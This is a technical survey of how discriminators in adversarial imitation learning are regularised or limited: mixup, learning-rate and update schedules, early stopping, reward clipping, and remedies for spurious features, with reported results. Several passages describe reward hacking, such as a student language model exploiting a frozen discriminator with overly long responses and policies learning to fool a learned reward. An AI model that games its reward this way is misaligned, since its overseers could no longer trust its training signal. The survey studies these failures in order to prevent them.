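*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) added mixup to such a classifier and reported that this made the reward smoother and easier to learn from. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used mixup with 200 goal images per task. *Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) blended hidden activations instead of pixels, with 1,024 generated goal images per task.

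Other robot systems combined mixup with further regularisers, which makes its own contribution hard to identify:

- *Dexterous Manipulation from Images* (2022) added label smoothing and dropout. It set α to 10, so about 95% of the weights fell between 0.29 and 0.71, a much stronger blend than any that Orsini and colleagues tried.
- *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) added spectral normalisation and random image shifts, because a classifier that easily separates goal states from the robot's states gives a sparse reward.
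- *REBOOT* (2023) added a gradient penalty for a robot hand and described the two regularisers together as essential for stable learning from images.

These reports show that engineers found mixup worth keeping on real robots, where every hour of training is expensive, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the resulting rewards rank a robot's states.

Jung, Lee and Yoon (2024) came closer to a controlled test in *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using three simulated walking and running tasks. They gave the learner 100 state-action pairs, only 25 of them from an optimal policy, and tried manifold mixup with and without their own method for learning better representations of states and actions. The scores are average total rewards over three runs, with standard errors.

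| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 478 ± 160 | 4,573 ± 194 | 1,982 ± 990 |
| Manifold mixup | 776 ± 1,805 | 4,728 ± 173 | 3,436 ± 16 |
| Representation learning | 3,765 ± 241 | 5,217 ± 30 | 3,040 ± 296 |
| Both | 3,966 ± 26 | 5,221 ± 75 | 3,403 ± 53 |

Manifold mixup alone clearly improved the average only on Walker2d, and even that result is weakened by the large standard error of the runs without mixup. More importantly, Jung and colleagues blended good demonstrations with poor ones, not expert data with agent data, and labelled each blend with an estimate of how likely it was to be optimal. The blends therefore gave the discriminator more varied demonstrations but did not give it examples that lay between the expert's data and the agent's.

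Mixup is still used in robot learning, though not always for rewards. *TGM-VLA* (2026) applies a version of it to the data that trains the policy. On a real robot arm, this raised the success rate from 40% to 90% with distracting objects in view and from 60% to 80% when the background changed, with ten trials per task. The model has no discriminator, so these results may have little bearing on whether blends make a better reward.

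## Limiting how much the discriminator is trained

Input noise, the bottleneck and mixup all change the discriminator's classification problem. A simpler option is to keep the problem the same and limit training so that the discriminator doesn't solve it too well. The table lists three ways to limit training and two techniques that are easy to confuse with them.

| Technique | What it changes | Effect on the discriminator's training |
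|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | The size of each discriminator update | Slower throughout |
| Fewer updates | The number of discriminator updates per policy update | Slower throughout |
| Freezing past a threshold | The timing of discriminator updates | Stops while the discriminator is well ahead of the policy |
| Actor early stopping | The length of the agent's episodes | No limit, but the agent data contain little success |
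| Reward clipping | The range of rewards the policy receives | None |

### What extra training does to the reward

A small example shows why the amount of training matters. Put one agent sample at −1 on a line and one expert sample at +1, and give the discriminator a single weight w, so that its logit at position x is wx. The average classification loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling as w grows. If w starts at zero and follows the gradient in small steps, it satisfies

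w + e^w = 1 + t

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. The next table gives the GAIL reward at the agent's position and at −0.5, a better state that the agent might try.

| t | w | Reward at −1 | Reward at −0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.010 | 0.097 | 0.09 |
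| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

The discriminator classifies both samples correctly as soon as training begins, so capping its training limits its confidence without changing its accuracy. With the GAIL reward, the gain from moving to the better state is small at first, peaks at around t = 7 and then fades. With the AIRL reward, the gain is w/2, which keeps growing. A cap therefore helps only the GAIL reward in this example.

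Here, halving the learning rate has the same effect as halving the number of updates. In practice the two differ, because the reward stays fixed between discriminator updates, so making fewer of them gives the policy a steadier target. Most systems also use the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps, so a weight can move by about the learning rate at each update even when the gradient is tiny. Over a million updates, a weight could move by about 1 at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and by about 100 at a rate of 10⁻⁴.

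### A learning rate far below the policy's

Orsini and colleagues tested six discriminator learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, varying dozens of other settings at the same time. Without a regulariser, lower rates performed markedly better, and 10⁻⁶ was best. The best learning rates for the policy were 100 to 300 times as high. Because 10⁻⁶ was the lowest rate tested, they ran another sweep with lower ones, which did no better.

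Two regularisers that change only the discriminator's loss showed the same pattern. One is an entropy bonus, which lowers the loss when the discriminator's outputs are uncertain. The other is PUGAIL, which assumes that some of the agent's data are already as good as the expert's. The learning rate made little difference with the remaining regularisers, including the gradient penalty, spectral normalisation and mixup. The recommended value for these was 3 × 10⁻⁵.

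Orsini and colleagues suspect that very slow training regularises the discriminator when nothing inside the network does. Mixup doesn't fit this explanation neatly because it changes only the training examples, though its soft labels may have a similar effect.

Orsini and colleagues also tested human demonstrations on two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates worked better with human demonstrations than with those from a trained agent. The researchers suggest that a discriminator can overfit more easily to the quirks of human behaviour.

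These results measure policy performance over the course of training, not how well the rewards ranked the agent's states. They also don't show that less discriminator training is always better. In most experiments, the discriminator and the policy had equal numbers of updates, and doubling the discriminator's updates relative to the policy's slightly improved performance on the hand-manipulation tasks. That comparison pooled all the regularisers, so it doesn't show whether an unregularised discriminator would also benefit.

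### Updating only when the policy catches up

A fixed learning rate or update ratio doesn't adjust to whether the discriminator or the policy is ahead. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) made the discriminator's updates depend on the reward the policy was earning. Their system, GAPT, plays chords to accompany a live melody without knowing which notes come next.

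The policy first learns from existing songs by supervised training. Reinforcement learning then improves it using the sum of three rewards: a score for how well the chords fit the melody, penalties for breaking simple rules, and a GAIL reward from a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with real ones. Without the GAIL reward, the policy learned to repeat a few chords that fit almost any melody.

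The discriminator follows a two-part schedule:

1. For the first 200 policy updates, it trains once every five policy updates.
2. After that, it trains only if the GAIL reward, averaged over the three latest policy updates, is above 1.0. Otherwise it stays frozen.

A reward of 1.0 corresponds to D = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The discriminator stays frozen if D is 0.5 for every sequence, because the reward is then only 0.69. However, the rule uses the average reward, not the average D, so a minority of very convincing sequences can have a large effect. If half the sequences have a D of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the average D is 0.5 but the average reward is 1.2, which is enough to restart the discriminator's training.

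Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator only 67 times over 1,000 policy updates. They made 40 of these updates in the first phase and 27 in the second, when they updated the discriminator about once every 30 policy updates. Each discriminator or policy update consisted of eight gradient steps. They also smoothed the discriminator's labels to reduce overfitting.

The threshold can stop a discriminator from getting stronger, but it can't weaken one that is already too strong. If the first phase produced a perfect separator, the GAIL reward would be near zero and the discriminator would stay frozen. GAPT's policy could still learn from its other two rewards and might eventually produce sequences that the discriminator scored higher. An agent trained only on the discriminator's reward would not have those other rewards, so the length of the first phase would matter more.

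#### Results with songs and musicians

Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of time that the melody note belonged to the chord being played. Their diversity score estimates the effective number of distinct chord patterns. They tested the systems on songs held out from the training collections and on a separate collection that was not used in training. ReaLchords is an earlier accompaniment system that also uses reinforcement learning.

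| System | Harmony, held-out songs | Diversity, held-out songs | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without a discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Chords in the real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

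The discriminator's reward restored about two thirds of the diversity that reinforcement learning had removed on the held-out songs, and about two fifths on the new collection. It did not reduce harmony on either. Across three training runs on the held-out songs, it raised diversity by an average of 4.6, about three times the standard deviation between runs. The gain in harmony was only about one standard deviation.

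Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems without knowing which was which. On average, they rated GAPT highest for harmony quality, adaptation speed and their sense of control. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for adaptation speed and control. The musicians did not try GAPT without its discriminator, and ReaLchords differed in other ways, including its training data, so the ratings don't show how much the discriminator contributed.

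None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the threshold either. The main ablation removes the whole adversarial reward, and the appendix varies the weights of the rewards, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the discriminator's input. No experiment compares the threshold of 1.0 with other values or with a fixed update ratio. GAPT shows that a discriminator with very few updates can provide a useful reward alongside other rewards, but a fixed ratio of one update in 15 might have worked as well.

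The test of the discriminator's input does support the general concern about strong discriminators. Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords reduced diversity on the held-out songs from 26.6 to 23.5 and harmony from 0.497 to 0.467. Wu and colleagues suspect that the extra information made it easier to memorise particular melody-chord pairs.

### Ending the agent's episodes early

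Once a robot can lift a block as reliably as the expert, lifting no longer distinguishes the agent data from the expert data. The discriminator can then reduce its loss only by using other differences, such as the position of an unrelated object. To address this, *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) proposed actor early stopping, which restarts each episode soon after the agent succeeds so that successful states remain rare in the agent data.

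Stopping episodes early keeps the reward for success high by making expert and agent data easier to separate, whereas the other remedies make them harder to separate. Suppose 50% of the states in the expert's data are successful. If the same is true of the agent's data, the optimal D for those states is 0.5 and the GAIL reward is 0.69. If early stopping reduces the agent's share to 5%, D rises to 0.91 and the reward to 2.4. The agent's data then no longer represent what the policy would do in a full episode, so the standard argument that training ends with matching distributions does not apply.

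The agent's true success is unknown during imitation, so the stopping rule uses the discriminator's score instead of a task reward. An episode ends after ten consecutive steps on which the score exceeds its median for the episode so far. This can work only if the discriminator gives higher scores to states near success.

Żołna and colleagues compared this rule with two others on three simulated tasks: lifting a block, putting it in a box and stacking it on another block. The agent learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task.

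- Applying the same rule to the true task reward worked best, but that reward would not be available in practice.
- The rule based on the discriminator's score reached human performance on all three tasks.
- Stopping after a fixed number of steps could be very effective, but no single number suited all three tasks. On the stacking task, performance was very sensitive to the choice.

Early stopping alone did not solve harder problems. In a lifting task with a different robot arm, GAIL with early stopping scored about 165 out of 200. Adding two irrelevant blocks to the scene cut the score to about 30, while a version that also discouraged the use of irrelevant features scored about 180. Early stopping removes one reason for the discriminator to rely on such features, but it can't stop the discriminator from using them when they already identify the expert's data.

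### Clipping the reward

Reward clipping replaces any reward outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. It can prevent a few extreme values from dominating a policy update, but it can't restore differences between rewards that perfect separation has removed. If the GAIL reward is almost zero for everything the agent does, an upper limit changes nothing. Clipping can even remove differences from the AIRL reward. With a lower limit of −5, agent states with rewards of −8 and −20 would both receive −5.

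In experiments by Orsini and colleagues, clipping gave small gains for the GAIL reward and none for the AIRL reward. Clipping helped considerably with FAIRL, a reward with an exponential term that can become very large.

Before each discriminator update, CREDO, the method in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023), discards expert samples whose reward has reached 5, which for the GAIL reward means a D of about 0.993. The discriminator then trains on the remaining expert samples and all the agent data. The cutoff is called a clipping threshold, but it does not clip the policy's reward.

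CREDO is therefore closer to a threshold applied to each expert sample separately. It can stop the discriminator from becoming ever more certain about the expert, but agent samples still push D towards zero, so CREDO doesn't directly prevent the agent's rewards from becoming flat.

### When more training helps

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) recommend training the discriminator more than the policy. They trained language models to answer mathematical, medical and scientific questions, using a reward learned from worked solutions. They argue that updating the discriminator only once per policy update leaves it under-trained, which makes the reward noisy and easy to exploit.

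They update the discriminator 250 times before the policy starts learning and then three times for every policy update. This makes 1,450 discriminator updates over 400 policy updates, compared with GAPT's 67 over 1,000 policy updates.

The two systems can differ so much because their discriminators' training examples are labelled differently. GAPT's discriminator, like GAIL's, learns to tell whether a sample came from real data or from the policy. Fanconi and colleagues instead label a policy's solution as positive if its final answer matches the expert's, and they add errors to expert solutions to create negative examples. A solution's source therefore no longer determines its label, and a discriminator that classifies better should also recognise correct reasoning better.

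In an ablation, a smaller model solved 31% of a set of school mathematics problems when the labels didn't depend on the answer, and 56% when they were based on whether the answer matched the expert's. Training the discriminator for longer is less risky with the answer-based labels because the difference between the classes is closer to the difference the reward should measure.

The full method beat supervised training in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, using the best of three reward designs for each combination. But Fanconi and colleagues did not vary the number of discriminator updates, so their results don't show that three updates worked better than one. When they varied the clipping range, the share of problems solved stayed between 52% and 58%, and no clipping did as well as the best range.

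More training can also make the reward less informative in language models. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) examines systems in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's responses. The discriminator compares the teacher's response with a group of the student's, and the loss for each student response is

log(1 + e^(r − r_T))

where r is the student's score and r_T the teacher's. This function curves upwards, so for any given average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's responses have the same score. With the teacher's score at 0, for example, student scores of −1 and −3 give an average loss of 0.18, while two scores of −2 give 0.13.

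The policy updates in these systems rescale the rewards within each group, which magnifies both noise and the small reward differences that can vanish in GAIL. In the paper's toy experiment, noise could easily change the order of the responses once their rewards were nearly equal. The discriminator could then give the policy a strong signal in the wrong direction.

### Why a frozen discriminator can be exploited

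Permanently stopping training once the discriminator is good is a risky way to keep the reward from flattening, because even a good discriminator's scores are reliable only near the data it has seen. Diwan and colleagues point out that a policy update can take the agent into states outside both the expert data and the earlier agent data, where the discriminator's output is arbitrary.

Some of these arbitrary scores will be too high, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards them. If the discriminator is still training, the states the policy reaches join the agent data and their scores fall. A frozen discriminator can't correct the error, so the policy can keep exploiting it. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a student trained against a frozen discriminator began producing excessively long responses after about 300 steps, while a student whose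 discriminator kept training remained stable for thousands of steps.

GAPT's threshold reduces this risk because its freeze is temporary. If the policy exploits the discriminator, the average reward rises, and the discriminator resumes training once that average passes 1.0. The discriminator would not correct exploitation that leaves the average below 1.0. A very low learning rate has a similar weakness, since the discriminator corrects its errors slowly. This may be one reason Orsini and colleagues gained nothing from learning rates below 10⁻⁶.

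Continuing to train the discriminator does not guarantee a sound reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can settle into a new form of exploitation that is harder to detect.

Training on stored data can help the discriminator keep detecting earlier errors. Orsini and colleagues got the best results by drawing agent samples from as large a store of past behaviour as possible, and Fanconi and colleagues mix samples from the 50 most recent batches. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses persistent comparisons to stabilise the reward, while training the student on its newest responses.

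### Choosing how much to train

The settings in these studies differ too much to support a universal ratio.

| Study | Policy learning rate | Discriminator learning rate | Discriminator updates per policy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orsini and colleagues, no regulariser | 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Żołna and colleagues | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | Not given |
| Wu and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.07 on average |
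| Fanconi and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 |

GAPT strictly limits how often its discriminator is updated, yet the discriminator's peak learning rate is 180 times the policy's. The policy starts from a pretrained model, which usually needs a very low learning rate. A rule such as "set the discriminator's rate 100 times lower than the policy's" therefore makes sense only for systems like those Orsini and colleagues tested, which have small networks and no regulariser inside the discriminator.

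Limiting training is most justified when the labels record only where the data came from and there are few enough demonstrations to memorise. Low scores on held-out demonstrations, or nearly identical rewards across the agent's states, suggest the discriminator has trained too much. More training makes sense when the labels reflect quality or when the policy changes faster than the discriminator can follow. Fanconi and colleagues watch for a learned reward that rises, or discriminator accuracy that falls towards 50%, while the policy gets no better at the task. Either can mean the policy has learned to fool the discriminator instead of imitating the expert.

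## When the discriminator separates the data by irrelevant features

Noise, a bottleneck, mixup and limits on training all make it harder for the discriminator to separate expert data from agent data. The most serious objection to all four methods is that none of them controls which differences the discriminator uses. If it relies on the colour of a gripper or the position of an unused object, its reward won't depend on how well the agent does the task. Żołna and colleagues call such features spurious. They argue that general regularisation cannot stop a discriminator from using them, and that strong regularisation can make the problem worse.

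### The argument, premise by premise

1. The labels record only where a sample came from, so any feature that differs between the two sources helps the discriminator reduce its loss.
2. Some of these features have nothing to do with the task, and the agent often can't change them. It doesn't choose the lighting, for example, or where objects start.
3. A general regulariser limits how much the discriminator uses its input, and therefore favours whichever features separate the data most cheaply.
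4. Spurious features are sometimes the cheapest. A tight limit then keeps them and squeezes out the features that show progress on the task.

The first premise follows from the training objective. The second premise makes the problem worse for a policy than for an image generator, because a generator controls every pixel and can copy a spurious feature. It also matters more once the agent succeeds as often as the expert.

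Work on ordinary classifiers supports the fourth premise in some settings. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows, in a simplified model, that a network learns a spurious feature first when it is common in the data and stronger than the real one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for one simple task, that the spurious feature dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. Stopping a discriminator's training early could therefore leave it relying mainly on spurious features.

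Mixup has a similar weakness. If the expert's gripper is white and the agent's is black, the gripper's brightness in a blended image equals the target label. A discriminator that uses only this brightness is optimal, and it gives every agent state a reward of zero. Input noise can hide small details, but a colour difference spread over many pixels remains detectable.

### A bottleneck with room for one feature

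Suppose the discriminator receives two yes-or-no features of each video frame. The first is whether the robot has lifted the block, which is true of 80% of expert frames and 20% of agent frames. The second is whether some unused blocks are in positions familiar from the demonstrations, which is true of 90% of expert frames and 10% of agent frames. The two features are independent among expert frames and among agent frames. The table gives the best discriminator's loss and its GAIL reward for agent frames with unfamiliar positions.

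| Features used | Average loss (nats) | Reward, block on table | Reward, block lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Positions only | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Lifting only | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

If the code can hold only one yes-or-no value, the loss is lowest when that value records the positions. This limit leaves the discriminator's accuracy at 90% but removes the reward for lifting. If the positions predicted the label correctly only 70% of the time, the best code would record lifting instead.

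*Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) describes the same order of priority in a very different application. The first components added to the compressed code described the most relevant feature more finely, and only later ones described the next feature.

The VDB's code is continuous, so the choice between features need not be so sharp. According to *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020), as compression loosens, an information bottleneck adds whichever component of the input correlates most strongly with the label. With only two labels, that component is the probability that the frame came from the expert, given all its features. In the example, that probability is 0.31 for a lifted block in an unfamiliar scene and 0.03 for a block on the table. An ideal VDB could therefore weaken both features without dropping either.

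This doesn't help when the positions identify the source perfectly, because the best code is then the same for every agent frame, lifted or not.

### Lifting a block with two others in view

Żołna and colleagues created this situation with a simulated robot arm that learned to lift a red block from camera images and 100 human demonstrations. The true task reward was 1 for each step on which the task was solved, up to 200, and was used only for evaluation. In the harder version, two irrelevant blocks were also in view. The ordinary discriminators reached perfect accuracy by memorising the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations.

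To test whether the positions caused the failure, the researchers copied the starting positions for the agent's training episodes from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use them to tell the two sources apart. GAIL with actor early stopping did much better than it had with new random positions, even though the evaluation episodes still used new ones.

The researchers also scored 25 held-out demonstrations. For GAIL with early stopping, the discriminator's output approached 1 on the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on the held-out ones. This test detects memorised positions but would miss a consistent difference between the expert's and the agent's data. If the expert's gripper always had a distinctive colour, for instance, the held-out demonstrations would show that colour too and score highly. When Żołna and colleagues changed the colour of the expert's gripper,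 GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting.

#### The oracle discriminator

In another test, an "oracle" discriminator gave a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame, as a discriminator would if it separated the two perfectly using only spurious features. Although this reward was the same for all of the agent's own frames, the agent still reached about half the final reward of TRAIL, the researchers' own method, on the simple lifting task.

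The agent could learn something because its reinforcement learning algorithm also trained on stored demonstrations, whose frames earned a reward of 1. From these, the algorithm could learn to value states like the expert's and move towards them. With the two extra blocks in view, the average reward was below 5. The learned values probably also depended on the positions of these irrelevant blocks, so they no longer applied to the agent's episodes.

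#### What general regularisation achieved

Żołna and colleagues tested data augmentation, which distorts the images before they reach the discriminator. They randomly changed brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated the images, and added Gaussian noise. The table gives the best average reward in the first 12 hours of training.

| Task | Method | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
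|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | GAIL with early stopping | about 115 | about 165 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | about 165 | about 155 |
| Lifting with two extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | about 5 | about 30 |
| Lifting with two extra blocks | TRAIL | about 10 | about 180 |

GAIL with augmentation was still far from solving the task with the extra blocks, which supports the objection. But TRAIL, the targeted remedy, also failed there without augmentation, so it depended on the general remedy. The experiment didn't test Gaussian noise separately from the other distortions.

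Spectral normalisation also failed with the extra blocks, although it did slightly better than plain GAIL. The researchers explain that a discriminator must locate blocks to reward lifting the red one. A regulariser that hid all block positions would also remove this useful information.

One general restriction did reduce the problem. The researchers trained a very small discriminator on top of a random image network with fixed weights, which made the spurious features harder to identify. With early stopping, this discriminator beat behavioural cloning on the task with extra blocks, but it still overfitted and did clearly worse than TRAIL. The experiments did not test an information bottleneck or mixup.

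### What compression discards

Peng and colleagues expect a bottleneck to have the opposite effect. They cite earlier work as showing that bottlenecks encourage networks to ignore irrelevant cues. The theory comes from Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, who define a nuisance n as something that affects the input x but carries no information about the label y. They prove that, if a code z keeps all the input's information about the label, then

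I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y)

The right-hand side is the information in the code beyond what is needed to predict the label. Compressing the code until this excess is zero removes all information about nuisances.

The proof doesn't cover a spurious feature in a discriminator, for two reasons. A feature that reveals whether a sample came from the expert carries information about the label, so it isn't a nuisance under this definition. The VDB also, by design, keeps less information than is needed to identify the label, so its code doesn't meet the proof's condition when the data are separable.

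Whether compression helps therefore depends on how the irrelevant feature relates to the source.

| Irrelevant feature | Example | Likely effect of a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Varies in the same way in both sources | Lighting that changes at random in every frame | Discards it |
| Would match with unlimited data, but is memorable in a small set | Starting positions in 100 demonstrations | May keep it |
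| Differs consistently between the sources | Gripper colour | Keeps it if it is the cheapest way to separate the data |

Memorised positions are a less obvious case, because with unlimited demonstrations the agent's and expert's blocks might follow the same distribution. Achille and Soatto distinguish the information in a network's weights, where it memorises training data, from the information in its code. A list of 100 starting positions can take up a lot of space in the weights, but the code records only whether the current position is on the list. That takes at most 0.693 nats, and a noisy version fits within the limit of 0.5 nats that Peng and colleagues used for motion. More demonstrations would make the list harder to memorise but wouldn't remove a consistent difference in colour.

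### Tests from 2026

Recent experiments confirm that lower discriminator accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful reward, but the results have other possible explanations. Zhu and Wang (*TAD*, 2026) trained a robot-control model to put objects on a plate, starting from a success rate of 26.2%. When the discriminator took states and actions as input, its accuracy reached about 0.998, and the policy's success rate was 25.4%. They then cut the discriminator's updates from 100 to 8 per step and smoothed its labels. Its accuracy fell to between 0.7 and 0.8, but the policy's success rate stayed at about 26%.

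Zhu and Wang suspect that the actions made the data too easy to separate. But the policy's learning rate was also very low in these runs. After they switched to joint positions and changed the reward, success remained at 26.2% until they raised the policy's learning rate, and then it reached 68.8%. The earlier discriminators might also have worked if the policy had learned faster.

In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained an agent to play a table-top game in which players use magnets to move pegs and hit a ball. They froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on agent data exceeded 75%. The discriminator's overall accuracy settled at 55–60%, but the agent mostly sat passively near the centre. The discriminator usefully gave higher scores when the peg was closer to the ball, but its output changed only from 0.50 to 0.52 across the whole range of distances, so the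 GAIL reward would change by only 0.05.

The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the agent's were at the limit of 1.0 on almost every step. Sohm and colleagues warn that the discriminator may have used this difference alone. Command size would have separated the data almost perfectly, so the discriminator's low accuracy suggests that it didn't fully use the difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a spurious feature or too little training weakened the reward.

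*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) tests selectivity more directly, though it uses behavioural cloning instead of a discriminator. In one task, a general penalty reduced the policy's response to task objects from 2.19 to 0.64 and its response to distractors from 0.31 to 0.09. Both fell by about 70%, so the policy was no more selective than before. A targeted penalty cut the response to distractors by 19% and to task objects by only 6%. A discriminator might behave differently, but Żołna and colleagues' third premise predicts this pattern.

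### Constraining sets

TRAIL tells the discriminator what to ignore by using two constraining sets, one of expert frames and one of agent frames. The researchers choose the sets so that only spurious features can tell them apart. Each discriminator update works as follows:

1. Compute the usual classification objective on ordinary expert and agent frames.
2. Measure the discriminator's accuracy on frames from the constraining sets.
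3. If that accuracy is 50% or higher, subtract the classification objective for the constraining frames. Training then makes the discriminator worse at separating them.

Żołna and colleagues used the first ten frames of each episode, when the robot has done little or nothing towards the task. Unused blocks largely stay where they start, so a discriminator that can't use their positions in the first frames will have difficulty using them later. Any number of frames from 1 to 20 worked well on the two tasks they checked, but performance fell gradually with more than 20. Later frames show progress on the task, which the constraint would also teach the discriminator to ignore.

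The sets can also come from a random policy run in both the expert's and the agent's environments. This worked about as well on a lifting task with extra blocks and a different robot appearance, but it requires access to the expert's environment.

TRAIL reached expert-level performance on four other manipulation tasks. Someone has to know which frames contain no information about the task, but doesn't have to list the irrelevant features. Early frames also don't show spurious differences that appear only later, such as an unusual way of holding the block. The researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to construct suitable sets of frames if irrelevant differences change during an episode.

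### Limiting only information about the source

A bottleneck can also target irrelevant information directly. The VDB limits everything that its code holds about the input. Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, limit only what the code reveals about whether an image came from the expert's environment or the agent's. A second network estimates this information during training. Their method, DisentanGAIL, has two limits:

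- For demonstrations and the agent's current behaviour, the code must hold less than 1 bit about the source.
- For images of random behaviour in both environments, it must hold almost none.

The second limit uses the same idea as TRAIL's constraining sets. Random behaviour makes no purposeful progress in either environment, so any feature that separates these images should be irrelevant to the task.

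Cetin and Celiktutan tested the method on simulated tasks where the expert and agent had different bodies and appearances. The table shows the best performance reached, averaged over five runs, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The confusion loss is an earlier remedy that penalises all information about the source with a fixed weight.

| Method | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Pusher | Striker |
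|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on source information | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Confusion loss | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| First limit only | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Both limits | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

On the pushing task, nearly all the improvement came with the second limit. That version also used the random behaviour as extra negative examples for the discriminator, so the limit may not account for all of the improvement.

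Cetin and Celiktutan also show why a limit on information about an observation's source can't be set to zero. In their small example, the expert is at the target in four of six observations and the agent in one of six, so being at the target suggests that an observation came from the expert. A code that contained no information about the source would therefore have to leave out whether the target had been reached.

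Experiments on two simpler tasks fit this explanation. Tightening the first limit reduced the information the code held about the true task reward. When both body and appearance differed, lowering the limit from 0.99 to 0.01 reduced performance from 0.92 to 0.63 on a pendulum task and from 0.86 to 0.58 on a reaching task. Intermediate limits did much less harm on the reaching task. Even a targeted limit can remove useful information if success helps to identify the expert.

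*Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) describes discriminators designed to ignore the source as still prone to unstable training. It replaces the discriminator with a video prediction model and rewards behaviour that matches the model's predictions.

#### Features that hold across settings

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) uses variation between demonstrators or earlier policies to find unreliable features. Its penalty grows when rescaling the discriminator's logits would improve classification for some of these demonstrators or policies. This discourages features whose relationship to the label varies between them, but it can't detect a spurious feature whose relationship to the label is the same for all of them.

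On four simulated walking and running tasks, GAIL earned higher average rewards with the penalty than with a gradient penalty based on mixup. On the four-legged Ant, for example, it averaged 4,291 with the penalty, 3,292 with the mixup-based one and 2,163 with neither. The differences between the two penalties were within the spread of the results on every task, and the researchers had not added a known spurious feature, so the scores don't establish that the method improved the reward by removing such a feature.

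### Treating agent data as partly successful

GAIL and TRAIL label all the agent's data as negative, including its successes. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the harm this does in a grid world where agents follow written instructions. As a diagnostic, they used the true reward to remove successful agent episodes from the discriminator's training data. The agent then needed at most a tenth as much experience to learn.

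Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, address the same problem without identifying the successful episodes. They treat agent data as an unlabelled mixture in which a share η is successful. The average loss on failures can then be estimated by subtracting the successful share from the loss on all agent data, with demonstrations standing in for the agent's successes. The discriminator minimises

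−η E_expert[log D] + max(0, η E_expert[log(1 − D)] − E_agent[log(1 − D)])

The second term estimates the loss on failures. The actual loss can't be negative, so the formula keeps the estimate from going below zero. In practice the floor can be set slightly below zero, and when the estimate falls below it, training reverses the sign of that term's gradient.

The floor removes the incentive for perfect separation. Suppose the discriminator confidently accepts all expert data, and η is 0.5. Rejecting all of the agent's data then gives no lower loss than accepting half of it. It also pushes the estimate below the floor, so the reversed updates raise the scores of some agent states.

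Xu and Denil tested this on walking, lifting and stacking, using image-based discriminators and demonstrations from a trained policy. All the methods did well at walking. On lifting, with 50 demonstrations, positive-unlabelled training came close to the expert and learned faster than GAIL with heavy augmentation. On stacking, with 200 demonstrations, it beat GAIL by a wide margin but did not reach the best possible performance.

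On the lifting task, the GAIL discriminator accepted fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations as training continued, while the positive-unlabelled discriminator kept accepting all of them and still rejected held-out failures. The positive-unlabelled discriminator also did better than GAIL when irrelevant objects had different shapes in the demonstrations and the agent's environment, a consistent difference that would have made the two easy to tell apart.

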